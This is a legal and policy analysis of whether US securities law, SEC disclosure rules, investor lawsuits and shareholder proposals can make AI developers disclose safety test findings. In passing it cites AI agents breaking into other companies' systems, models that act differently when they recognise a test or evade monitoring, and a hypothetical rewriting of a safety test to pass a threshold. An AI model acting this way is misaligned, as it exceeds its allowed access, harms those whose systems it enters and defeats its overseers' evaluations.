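According to PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025), the draft asked companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report how they are using it, including any material effects on their operations and customers. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) explains that the draft would add AI guidance to existing items of Regulation S-K, including those on the business, lawsuits, cybersecurity and management's discussion of results,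 rather than create a new form.

The committee mainly argued that companies disclose so differently that investors cannot compare them. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the committee's complaint about a "lack of consistency". The draft drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025). The 2024 report covered 434 large companies in a single year, but the much bigger Maastricht study had similar findings.

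SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea on the day of the vote. He said the SEC's rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reports that he thinks investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules", which state a general standard and leave companies to apply it.

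Experience with cybersecurity gives some support to doubts about an AI disclosure rule. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. An AI rule might similarly produce longer boilerplate without more useful information. A definition of AI could also go out of date quickly or be so broad that it covers every spreadsheet with a forecasting tool.

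Principles-based rules work poorly for safety findings because companies decide in private what the rules require them to disclose. Google decided that the Gemini break-ins did not need disclosing, and nobody outside the company could question that decision until a newspaper found out about the break-ins. Clear guidance would at least give investors a standard to hold a company to.

The committee's recommendation would have done little in that case either. It concerns companies that use AI, such as a bank that replaces call-centre staff with a chatbot, and would have them report how the technology affects their business. A developer's tests of an unreleased model do not clearly count as using AI in this sense. A developer could comply in full by describing its products and naming the board committee that oversees AI.

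A rule that covered safety findings would probably have to define the events, as Item 1.05 does. It might require a listed developer to file an 8-K whenever its model enters another company's systems without permission. Mining companies must report certain orders from safety inspectors whether or not the orders are material. If the AI rule worked the same way, the developer could not rely on its own judgment of what investors care about. Critics would say that such a rule uses securities law to protect the public and floods investors with small incidents. The first objection is serious for the SEC, whose job is to protect investors, and it is one reason the mining rule came from Congress. The Maastricht researchers want the SEC to consider more targeted rules, particularly for companies that develop high-impact AI, but they do not say which events those rules should cover.

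Even the committee's milder version has little chance under Atkins. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) says it is unlikely to lead to SEC rules or guidance, but useful to companies that want to improve their disclosures voluntarily.

### Shorter and less frequent reports

The SEC is trying to reduce what companies must report. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, extended his review of Regulation S-K from executive pay to the rest of the regulation. JD Supra's *SEC Announces Regulation S-K Review, Which Could Significantly Reduce Required Disclosures* lists risk factors among the subjects on which he invited comments. It also points out that many foreign investors choose US markets because companies there disclose so much.

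The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation objects in its comments to the SEC, *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), that many disclosure requirements apply whether or not the information is material. Making materiality the only standard would change little in the risk factors, because Item 105 already uses it. It would matter more for Item 106, the annual cybersecurity disclosure, parts of which apply even if no particular threat is material.

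Atkins's wish for much shorter risk-factor sections could affect AI disclosure more. A short list of managers' real worries might be more informative than boilerplate, but it might leave out AI safety. Alphabet's managers, for example, might worry more about online advertising, which brought in more than 70% of the company's revenue in 2025, and about the several antitrust cases it faces.

Cutting the general warning about AI would also remove a possible ground for a lawsuit, because *Macquarie* rules out Rule 10b-5(b) claims over pure silence. A warning that AI models "could" cause harm gives investors almost no information when the company files it, but if the company was hiding an incident, it may be the only statement they can sue over. A shorter section would therefore help investors only if companies replaced the boilerplate with facts, and no rule proposed so far would require that.

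Less frequent reporting would have a similar effect. Alphabet updates its risk factors in its 10-Qs, as it did in the *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for January to March 2026. If it reported half-yearly, it would have to reconsider the accuracy of its warnings once between annual reports instead of three times.

In September, Cahill wrote that the half-yearly proposal had met considerable opposition but that the SEC was widely expected to adopt it soon. The SEC had not done so by late November. Its separate proposal to extend lighter reporting duties to more companies could take effect as early as 2027 if the SEC adopted the final rules before the end of 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026). Even if the half-yearly proposal is adopted, large developers might keep reporting quarterly because analysts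 and lenders expect it. A developer could also publish quarterly financial results voluntarily without repeating its risk factors.

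## Misleading claims about AI, and promises about safety

AI developers publish much more about their models than the SEC requires, including safety policies, system cards and interviews with their chief executives. Any of it could contain the misleading statement that an investor has needed since *Macquarie*. The SEC and private investors have already sued dozens of companies over what they said about AI, though nearly all of those companies had exaggerated their technology.

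Misleading claims about AI are usually called AI washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, was using the term by December 2023, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024). King, Coleman and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, define it as exaggerating or misrepresenting the role, sophistication or impact of AI. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes failing to disclose the technology's material risks. A developer that praised its new model and hid a dangerous test result would be AI washing under the wider definition, but the SEC's cases so far fit the narrower one.

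### The SEC's cases

| Target | Claim | What the SEC found or alleges | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser, March 2024 | Its AI could predict which companies and trends were about to "make it big" | It did not use AI as it claimed | Advisers Act, Sections 206(2) and 206(4) | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It did not use AI as it claimed | Advisers Act, Sections 206(2) and 206(4) | $175,000 penalty |
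| Presto Automation, restaurant technology company, January 2025 | Promoted Presto Voice, an AI product that takes drive-through orders | For a time, another company owned and ran the speech recognition in every unit in use | Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2); Exchange Act, Section 13(a) | Settlement without a payment |
| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, April 2025 | The app completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Securities Act, Section 17(a); Exchange Act, Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Pending, with parallel criminal charges |

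The SEC (2024) announced the two settlements with investment advisers on the same day. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) describes them as the SEC's first explicit AI-related actions against advisers. The Advisers Act protects an adviser's clients, so the SEC could not use it against a developer that misled its shareholders.

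Presto's case is more relevant to AI developers, because Presto was listed on the Nasdaq and made the statements in its SEC filings and elsewhere. Its product existed and used AI, but Presto misled investors by leaving out who owned the technology, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025), so the case was about a half-truth. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) adds that the SEC also charged Presto under Rule 13a-15(a), which requires listed companies to maintain controls over their disclosures. The SEC needs to show only negligence to prove a breach of Section 17(a)(2), which covers misleading statements in the sale of securities. Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that Presto nevertheless paid nothing.

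Nate was a private company, and Saniger raised more than $42 million by selling its shares, according to the SEC (2025). Prosecutors allege that he told investors the app succeeded on its own in 93% to 97% of cases, when its automation rate was "effectively zero" and call-centre workers in the Philippines were doing the shopping. He has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes his case as the first over AI disclosure to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it may be the first to test the limits of this kind of liability.

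Misleading claims about AI can lead to prison. In 2025, the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, received a sentence of a year and a day. Kubient's offering documents had claimed that its AI fraud detector had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, but according to the SEC it had analysed no actual data.

The SEC then brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In August it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had invented a waiting list of customers for its marketplace of AI models. The start-up had raised more than $5.3 million and settled for just over $100,000, according to Perera's *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (2026). In September the SEC sued the operators of two apparent confidence scams, Cryptoaiml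 and TSAI Pro. One had advertised AI trading signals as 98% accurate, and the other rented out trading bots that did not exist.

In late October the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency would act where companies' AI disclosures fell short. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) and Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) both expect the next cases to be about financial disclosures, such as whether companies have explained their spending on data centres or deals in which a chipmaker invests in its customer.

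### Investors' class actions

Private lawsuits are more common than SEC cases. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025 and 15 in 2024. They made up 13% of new cases but 73% of the fall in market value, which Cornerstone measures at the end of the period each lawsuit covers. That measure includes falls unrelated to the alleged fraud, so it reflects the size of the defendants more than the strength of the claims. The D&O Diary, which counts differently, had reached 24 by the end of September, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

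Investors usually sue because a company's growth or profits disappointed them. A pension fund sued Apple, alleging that the company had promoted a smarter version of Siri before it had a working one. Oracle's investors sued over its statements about AI spending. Investors also accuse companies including Microsoft of hiding the cost of moving to generative AI.

Judges have dismissed many of these claims. In August 2026, a New York judge dismissed a case against TELUS International, finding that the company did have AI capabilities and that investors had not identified a specific false statement about a product. The software companies GitLab and UiPath won final dismissals of suits over AI-related growth the same year. In an older case against C3.ai, the court dismissed the fraud claims but kept a narrow claim about the company's initial public offering documents.

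Of the settled cases, the one against Evolv Technologies, which makes AI-powered weapons detectors, comes closest to being about safety. Investors alleged that Evolv had overstated how well the detectors worked and had misreported revenue. In April 2026, Evolv asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement. Missing a gun is dangerous, but the investors were still complaining that a product did less than the company had promised.

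### Why danger is missing from these cases

An undisclosed dangerous capability is nearly the reverse of AI washing, because the model can do more than the public knows. Overstatement is easier to prove. Investigators could find the people who were doing Nate's shopping, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model that evades its monitoring in a few test runs is dangerous. A disappointing forecast is also more likely than a worrying safety result to cause the fall in share price that investors need in order to sue.

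People who have sued AI developers over dangerous behaviour have tended to use laws other than securities law. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over break-ins by AI agents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute and asks for a court order, so the organisations did not have to own shares or lose money on them. The same month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put speed ahead of safeguards, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A shareholder lawsuit accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags over AI, but it is about copyright and biometric data, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused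 Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

The rules on fraud can apply to false claims about safety as well as those about capability or revenue, provided the claims are material. But developers tend to discuss safety through general statements, opinions or promises, and courts treat all three more leniently than statements of fact.

### Codes of conduct and safety records

Judges dismiss claims over statements they consider puffery, meaning praise so vague or optimistic that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The closest precedents for a developer's safety policy are rulings on codes of conduct, which companies also use to tell the public how they intend to behave.

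Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code after a 2006 scandal over spying on its directors and on journalists. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company found that he had broken the code, and the shares fell. Investors sued, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it states the conduct a company prefers without implying that everyone always complies. The judges feared that any other reading could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a similar view of the insurer Cigna's statements about its efforts to follow Medicare rules.

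A New York trial judge ruled differently that year in a case against Signet, the owner of the jewellery chains Kay and Jared. Signet had written in its code of conduct that it made employment decisions solely on merit, but female employees alleged that managers traded promotions for sex. The judge held that the statement was specific enough to be true or false, and that Signet had used its code to reassure investors about those allegations. Signet settled in 2020 for $240 million, although the lawsuit also covered its customer loans.

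Courts have been more willing to hear investor lawsuits over statements about physical safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, investors alleged that the company had called safety its first priority while publishing understated accident rates. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The published rates helped the investors because they could be checked, unlike a slogan about safety.

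Boeing is the clearest example of a company that was penalized for calling its product safe. In November 2018, weeks after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, it assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal review had already identified a safety problem in the plane's flight-control software and that Boeing had begun to redesign the software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting the findings. The SEC charged Boeing only with negligence and relied partly on Section 17(a)(2), the provision it later used against Presto.

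### What *Omnicare* adds

A developer can also present its view of a model as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a pharmacy company's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, Justice Elena Kagan described three ways an opinion can mislead. The speaker may not hold it. The statement may contain a false fact, as when a manufacturer says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it uses a patented technology, but it does not use that technology. Or the speaker may leave out facts about how it reached the opinion, if a reasonable investor would be misled without them.

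Kagan illustrated the last of these with a hypothetical company that declared its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors would expect the opinion to have a better basis. But a company need not mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's when six senior colleagues disagreed. Investors must also consider any hedges and disclaimers that accompany the opinion.

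Under Rule 10b-5, investors must show scienter as well, so a careless but honest opinion is not enough.

### "Our models are safe"

On its own, this sentence is probably puffery. "Safe" has no agreed meaning for an AI model, and a judge could reasonably conclude that investors do not take the word to mean the model never causes harm. Context can change that, as it did for Boeing. If the developer published the sentence the day after a newspaper reported that its model had broken into a hospital's network, investors would read it as a response to the report.

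Even then, the developer would argue that it had only offered an opinion. Under Kagan's example, it could stay silent about a disagreement in which six senior researchers thought the model was ready for release and one new employee did not. But if the head of its safety team had advised against release, or if nobody had tested the model for cyberattacks, leaving that out would probably make the sentence misleading.

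Investors would also have to show that the sentence was untrue in some sense they could define. A single harmful answer would not be enough. They would have a better case if the developer's own policy defined "safe" as, for example, refusing 99% of requests for help with weapons, and the developer's tests had found a refusal rate of 90%.

To prove scienter, plaintiffs would need a document like Google's Privacy Bug Memo, showing that whoever made or approved the statement knew about the test result that contradicted it. Results that only the testing team knew about probably would not be enough.

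### "We test every model before release"

A developer's claim that it tests every model before release is a statement of fact, so neither puffery nor *Omnicare* would protect the developer much. The claim is false if the developer released even one model without testing it, and the release records should show whether that happened. They should also show who approved the release, which makes scienter easier to prove than for a general claim of safety. A developer that knowingly skipped its tests to meet a launch date would face serious legal risk if investors considered the omission important.

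Most disputes would be about what counts as a test. A developer might test a version of the model, train it for another three weeks and release the result, or it might spend an afternoon on a test for which its own policy allows a month. A claim to have tested the model could be literally true in both cases, but investors would argue that it implied tests of the released model that were thorough enough to be informative.

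Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that this significantly limits its ability to assess safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also warned that models might develop too quickly to leave enough time for evaluation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Those warnings make it legally safer for Anthropic to tell investors that it tests its models. A developer that advertised its tests without disclosing that it had seen the same problem would be telling a half-truth.

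### "We will not release a model above this threshold"

The threshold makes this too specific to be puffery, but it is a promise, and breaking a promise is not in itself fraud. Investors would have to show that when the developer made the promise, it did not intend to keep it or knew that it could not. A developer that sincerely adopts the policy in January and abandons it under pressure in October did not lie in January. If the developer is listed, the safe harbour for forward-looking statements may also protect the promise.

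The promise can still imply something about the present. If the developer repeats it to investors after a model on sale has crossed the threshold, they are likely to infer that no model on sale has done so.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. Its new model scores 23%. The team rewrites the test instructions, gets 18%, releases the model and announces that the model is below the threshold. That announcement is partly an opinion about which test was better. If the team had a good scientific reason for the change, the developer would have a reasonable defence. If the team ran five versions of the test and published only the one result below 20%, *Omnicare* suggests that investors were entitled to know how the developer had reached its conclusion. Emails linking the change to the launch date would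 help to prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness).

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly changed its safety policy, removing a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. In November, the day before its shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing it of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while stepping back from earlier commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

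That accusation looks weak as a fraud claim by people who bought in the offering. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a public log of changes going back to 2023, and the commitment had been gone for nine months. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the prospectus also described decisions to release a model as judgement calls and said Anthropic could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. An earlier private investor would have to prove that Anthropic never meant to keep the commitment.

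### Putting a price on a safety promise

Even a false promise leads to damages only if it affected the share price. A more recent lawsuit against Boeing, over its safety statements in the years before a panel blew off one of its planes in January 2024, shows how hard that effect is to calculate. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Virginia, reversed an order letting investors sue as a class. According to Cornerstone, the judges faulted the investors for not explaining how they would measure how much Boeing's statements had inflated its share price on any given day. Investors in an AI developer would face the same difficulty after an attack by its model, because part of any fall in the share price would reflect the attack itself rather than the false promise.

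### Whether liability makes companies say less

Some people worry that lawsuits over safety claims would leave outsiders knowing less about a company's models than if nobody could sue. Detailed safety statements give investors something to sue over, while saying nothing about a safety problem is mostly legal, so the company's lawyers will advise it to say less.

Securities law does give companies a reason to keep their statements general. Hewlett-Packard won its case over a vague code of conduct, while Signet and Massey had to defend specific claims. The Second Circuit gave companies another reason in May 2026, when it ruled for the clothing retailer Gap in a case over Gap's warning that it might misjudge demand. According to Cornerstone's summary, the judges distinguished risks that are "ubiquitous" in an industry from more discrete ones tied to particular events.

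The second step, that silence is mostly lawful, is also right under securities law, but California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to report on safety. Developers cannot stay silent about what they must report, so liability gives them a reason to report it accurately.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that lawyers will advise silence. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to have a reasonable basis for statements about AI and to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. *Artificial Intelligence Stays In The SEC's Cross-hairs* (Wang, 2024) repeats the SEC staff's advice to tailor disclosures and avoid boilerplate. Neither recommends silence, although a nervous client could easily read a warning about metrics as a reason not to publish any. Law firms may also give blunter advice in private.

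Research on other kinds of disclosure is mixed, but two studies support the worry that the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. The accounting researchers Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied companies sued in 827 class actions over disclosure and found in 2009 that they gave investors less information afterwards. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in 2018 that companies published more forecasts after their home states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf.

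But Joel Houston and colleagues found in 2019 that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell. They studied legal changes that made class actions easier or harder, including a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that made scienter harder to prove. Douglas Skinner had earlier found that companies announced very bad quarterly results ahead of schedule about 25% of the time, and other results less than 10% of the time. He thought fear of lawsuits was part of the reason, since fewer buyers are misled when a company reveals bad news early.

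Unlike quarterly results, an AI test result may never become public, and that is probably the most important difference between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a bad result would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales. If the developer hides the result and somebody leaks it, the developer will lose $150 million in sales, plus $250 million in lawsuits if the result contradicts safety claims it has made. A developer that made such claims would lose $400 million from a leak, so it does better to publish if the chance of a leak is above 25%. A developer that made none would lose $150 million, so it does better to publish only if the chance is above about 67%.

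In this example, liability therefore gives a developer that has already talked about safety a stronger reason to reveal a bad result, but it also gives every developer a reason not to talk about safety in the first place. Leaks, outside testers and employees who speak publicly strengthen the incentive to reveal bad results. According to The State of AI, a company that describes its risks candidly in a filing gives plaintiffs' lawyers a document they can use, but if it plays down the risks, a senior safety researcher may contradict it under his own name.

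Developers also have commercial reasons to keep talking about safety. Businesses want assurances before they let an AI agent into their systems, and a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. Kagan responded similarly in *Omnicare* when the company argued that liability for opinions would deprive investors of useful information. She thought companies had plenty of incentives to speak, and could protect themselves by explaining the basis of an opinion or how tentative it was. She added that Congress had wanted "better, not just more, information".

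Initial public offerings provide some evidence for her view, because buyers can sue over omissions from a prospectus without proving intent. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, and SpaceX about 38 of 277. Anthropic wrote at length about risk under the strictest liability in securities law, but it may still not have been candid. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

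Congress could also encourage candour by protecting developers from investor lawsuits over safety test results that they publish in good faith. American pilots can similarly avoid a penalty, in most cases, for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential NASA programme, which removes their names before publishing the reports. Protecting developers would remove one reason to withhold bad results, but it would also protect a developer that published reassuring results from a weak test, unless investors could still sue over results selected to mislead them.

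## The shareholder proposal rule and the plan to repeal it

Shareholders can use Rule 14a-8 to ask an AI developer what its safety tests found without having to prove that the company lied or that its share price fell. The rule has existed in some form since 1942. SEC staff stopped reviewing disputes over it in stages between November 2025 and August 2026. The SEC proposed repealing the rule in September 2026, but it was still in force in early December.

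### How a proposal reaches the ballot

To propose that Alphabet report each year on every case in which one of its models entered another company's systems, a shareholder must have continuously held at least $2,000 of its voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) set these thresholds and stopped small investors from pooling their holdings to reach them. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering cannot qualify to submit a proposal to Anthropic before November 2027.

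She may submit one proposal for each meeting. The proposal and her argument for it may total no more than 500 words, so she could describe the Gemini break-ins but not much else. She must also tell the company when she is available to meet with it, keep her shares until the annual meeting, and present the proposal there or send someone to present it. If nobody attends to present it and she has no good reason, the company can refuse her proposals for the next two calendar years.

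The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If it sent out that statement on 20 April 2026, a shareholder has until 21 December to submit a proposal for the 2027 statement. If a model broke into a hospital's network in January 2027, shareholders could not use the rule to bring the matter to a vote until spring 2028.

A company that wants to leave the proposal out must give the SEC and the shareholder its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. For a filing planned for 20 April 2027, the deadline would be 30 January. The company must show that one of the rule's grounds for exclusion applies.

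### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

The rule has 13 substantive grounds for exclusion. These are the ones a company would be most likely to use against a proposal on AI safety. The examples are invented.

| Ground | What the company may leave out | Possible use against a safety proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Improper subject | A proposal that state law does not let shareholders vote on | An order to stop training a model |
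| False or vague wording | A proposal that is materially misleading or too vague to carry out | A request to release only "safe" models, with no definition |
| Relevance | A matter under 5% of assets, earnings and sales that is not otherwise significant to the business | A request about AI at a company that hardly uses it |
| Ordinary business | A matter of day-to-day management | A request to change how engineers run a test |
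| Already done | A request the company has substantially carried out | A request for a safety report at a developer that publishes system cards |
| Duplication | A proposal that largely repeats one the company received earlier for the same meeting | Another proposal on how the board oversees AI |
| Resubmission | A subject that won too few votes in recent years | A repeat of last year's unpopular proposal |

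An AI developer could rarely exclude a safety proposal as irrelevant, because AI is central to its business. In 1985 a federal court even made a food importer print a proposal about the treatment of geese, although foie gras brought in only $79,000 of the company's $141 million in revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court gave weight to the ethical importance of the subject.

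A developer that publishes a lot can more easily argue that it has already done what a shareholder asks. The shareholder would need to identify something its reports leave out. For example, system cards usually cover a model at launch, so a request for an annual list of incidents would be harder to dismiss on that ground.

The resubmission ground lets a company exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the past five years, with the latest vote in the past three. Support in the latest vote must have been below 5% if they have voted once, below 15% if twice, or below 25% if three or more times. Until 2020 the thresholds were 3%, 6% and 10%.

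These percentages are of all votes cast, so dual-class shares make them harder to reach. If a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that half of the outside votes support, the proposal gets 20% overall. The shareholder can resubmit it after the first and second votes but not after the third, when the threshold is 25% and reaching it would take 62.5% of the outside votes.

### Ordinary business and the Apple proposal

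The SEC added the ordinary business exclusion in 1954. In 1998 it justified the exclusion by saying that some tasks are so basic to running a company from day to day that shareholders cannot practically oversee them, and that shareholders should not micromanage complex matters. A proposal on an ordinary subject can still go to a vote if it raises a social policy issue significant enough to transcend day-to-day business.

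The exception grew out of disputes in the 1970s. In 1970 a federal appeals court considered a proposal asking Dow Chemical to stop making napalm. Dow wanted to exclude the proposal both as ordinary business and as a political cause. The court worried that companies could use these two grounds to reject almost any proposal as either too specific or too general. In 1976 the SEC said that proposals with significant policy implications would generally fall outside the ordinary business exclusion.

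A proposal that an AI developer publish the failure rate of each safety filter every month would probably count as micromanagement, while a request to "address the risks of AI" might be too vague. Shareholders therefore tend to ask for a report on how the board oversees a particular risk, which is less likely to be excluded but may reveal less than the failure rates would.

In January 2024 the SEC's staff considered whether the exception covered a proposal about AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, had asked Apple to report on its use of AI in its operations and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business, but the staff refused to support excluding it, finding that it transcended ordinary business and did not micromanage the company. Apple's shareholders voted on it the following month.

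The staff were then following a 2021 bulletin that told them to consider a policy issue's importance to society rather than its link to the company. Mark Uyeda, a Republican SEC commissioner, criticised the change in *Remarks At The Society For Corporate Governance 2023 National Conference* (Uyeda, 2023). He said that staff had accepted 40% of companies' ordinary business arguments and rejected 25% in the year before the bulletin, and had accepted 23% and rejected 54% in the year after.

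Staff Legal Bulletin 14M reversed it on 12 February 2025, and the staff went back to asking whether an issue was significant to the company that received the proposal. In *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M*, Caroline Crenshaw (2025), then a Democratic commissioner, named AI among the subjects affected. She objected that the bulletin came in the middle of proxy season, when companies could still revise their arguments but most shareholders could no longer rewrite their proposals.

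Apple might well have won under the new test, because the union's proposal concerned how it used AI internally, not a product it depended on for income. A proposal to Alphabet or Anthropic about how their own models behave would have a much stronger link to the business, but the company could still argue that deciding how to test a model is its managers' job. According to EIN Presswire's *Beyond the Pendulum*, an analysis from the shareholders' side, most exclusions staff allowed in the 2025 season were on ordinary business grounds, and few companies succeeded in arguing that a proposal was irrelevant to them.

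### How the SEC's staff withdrew

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the SEC staff for a no-action letter, which said that the staff would not recommend enforcement action. The letters were not binding, but companies and shareholders usually accepted the staff's answer. The process cost shareholders little, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, describes the staff as a fair arbiter in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*.

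On 9 October 2025, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in a speech in Delaware that the rule needed a "fundamental reassessment". He questioned whether Delaware law lets shareholders submit precatory (non-binding) proposals. He had "high confidence" that SEC staff would agree with a company that argued Delaware law does not allow them and supported the argument with a lawyer's opinion. By some estimates, about 98% of proposals are precatory.

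The staff announced on 17 November that they would not answer most requests for the 2026 season, citing the backlog after a government shutdown. The only exception was the state-law argument that Atkins had described. According to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025), a company could still get a letter saying that the staff did not object if it gave an "unqualified representation" that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The staff did not check whether the company had such a basis.

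On 14 August 2026 the SEC staff stopped sending those letters too, and dropped the exception for state law. Keel, May and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, consider the practical effect small, since the letters had never evaluated a company's reasons for excluding a proposal. Companies must still file those reasons with the SEC, so the public can read why a developer left out a proposal about safety.

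Companies had included 66% of known proposals by 15 June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). But A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts only 627 proposals submitted in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than in 2025. Proposals on social issues, the category into which most AI proposals fall, dropped by about a third, while those on corporate governance rose by about a fifth. The inclusion rate may therefore have risen because shareholders stopped submitting the proposals that companies were most likely to exclude.

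### The lawsuits of 2026

With no one else to settle the dispute, shareholders who disagreed with an exclusion had to go to court or give up. They filed six lawsuits in the 2026 season. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026), which covers the first five, reports fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years.

New York City pension funds sued AT&T on 17 February over a proposal that it disclose workforce diversity data. AT&T had called the subject ordinary business but agreed nine days later to include the proposal. PepsiCo conceded one day after a shareholder backed by the animal rights group PETA sued it. The police equipment maker Axon contested a suit by a foundation seeking disclosure of its political spending, and the judge ordered it to produce a witness who could explain how hard it would be to compile the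 records. The other two suits concerned deforestation and climate losses.

Three of the six cases settled, one went the shareholder's way and two went essentially the companies' way, though one of those two was still pending in late November. AT&T and PepsiCo settled quickly, which suggests that some companies will print a proposal to avoid a court fight before their annual meeting. That helps pension funds, foundations and people backed by a campaign group, but an individual with $2,000 of Alphabet shares could not sensibly pay a lawyer to sue over a 500-word proposal.

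### The proposal to repeal the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed to repeal the whole rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC also proposed to amend Rule 14a-4, which governs proxy cards, to make it easier for management to vote against proposals it leaves off the card.

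Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC had not held a final vote by 1 December (McRitchie 2026, *Lobby Day*). James McRitchie, a veteran sponsor of shareholder proposals and the plaintiff in the Meta case about diversified shareholders, thinks a vote could come before the 2027 season. A&O Shearman thinks a final decision is unlikely to affect that season and expects opponents to challenge any repeal in court.

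The SEC's main argument is about its own legal powers:

1. Section 14(a) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC regulate how people solicit proxies.
2. This power covers misleading statements and disclosure, but not what shareholders may vote on.
3. State law decides what shareholders may propose.
4. Rule 14a-8 regulates what they may propose by federal standards.
5. The rule therefore exceeds the SEC's powers, however old it is.
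6. The SEC should therefore repeal it.

#### The limits of Section 14(a)

The statute's broad wording bans soliciting proxies in breach of any rules the SEC thinks necessary "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that the SEC reads this wording in context as a power to ban false statements and to make sure shareholders know what they are voting on.

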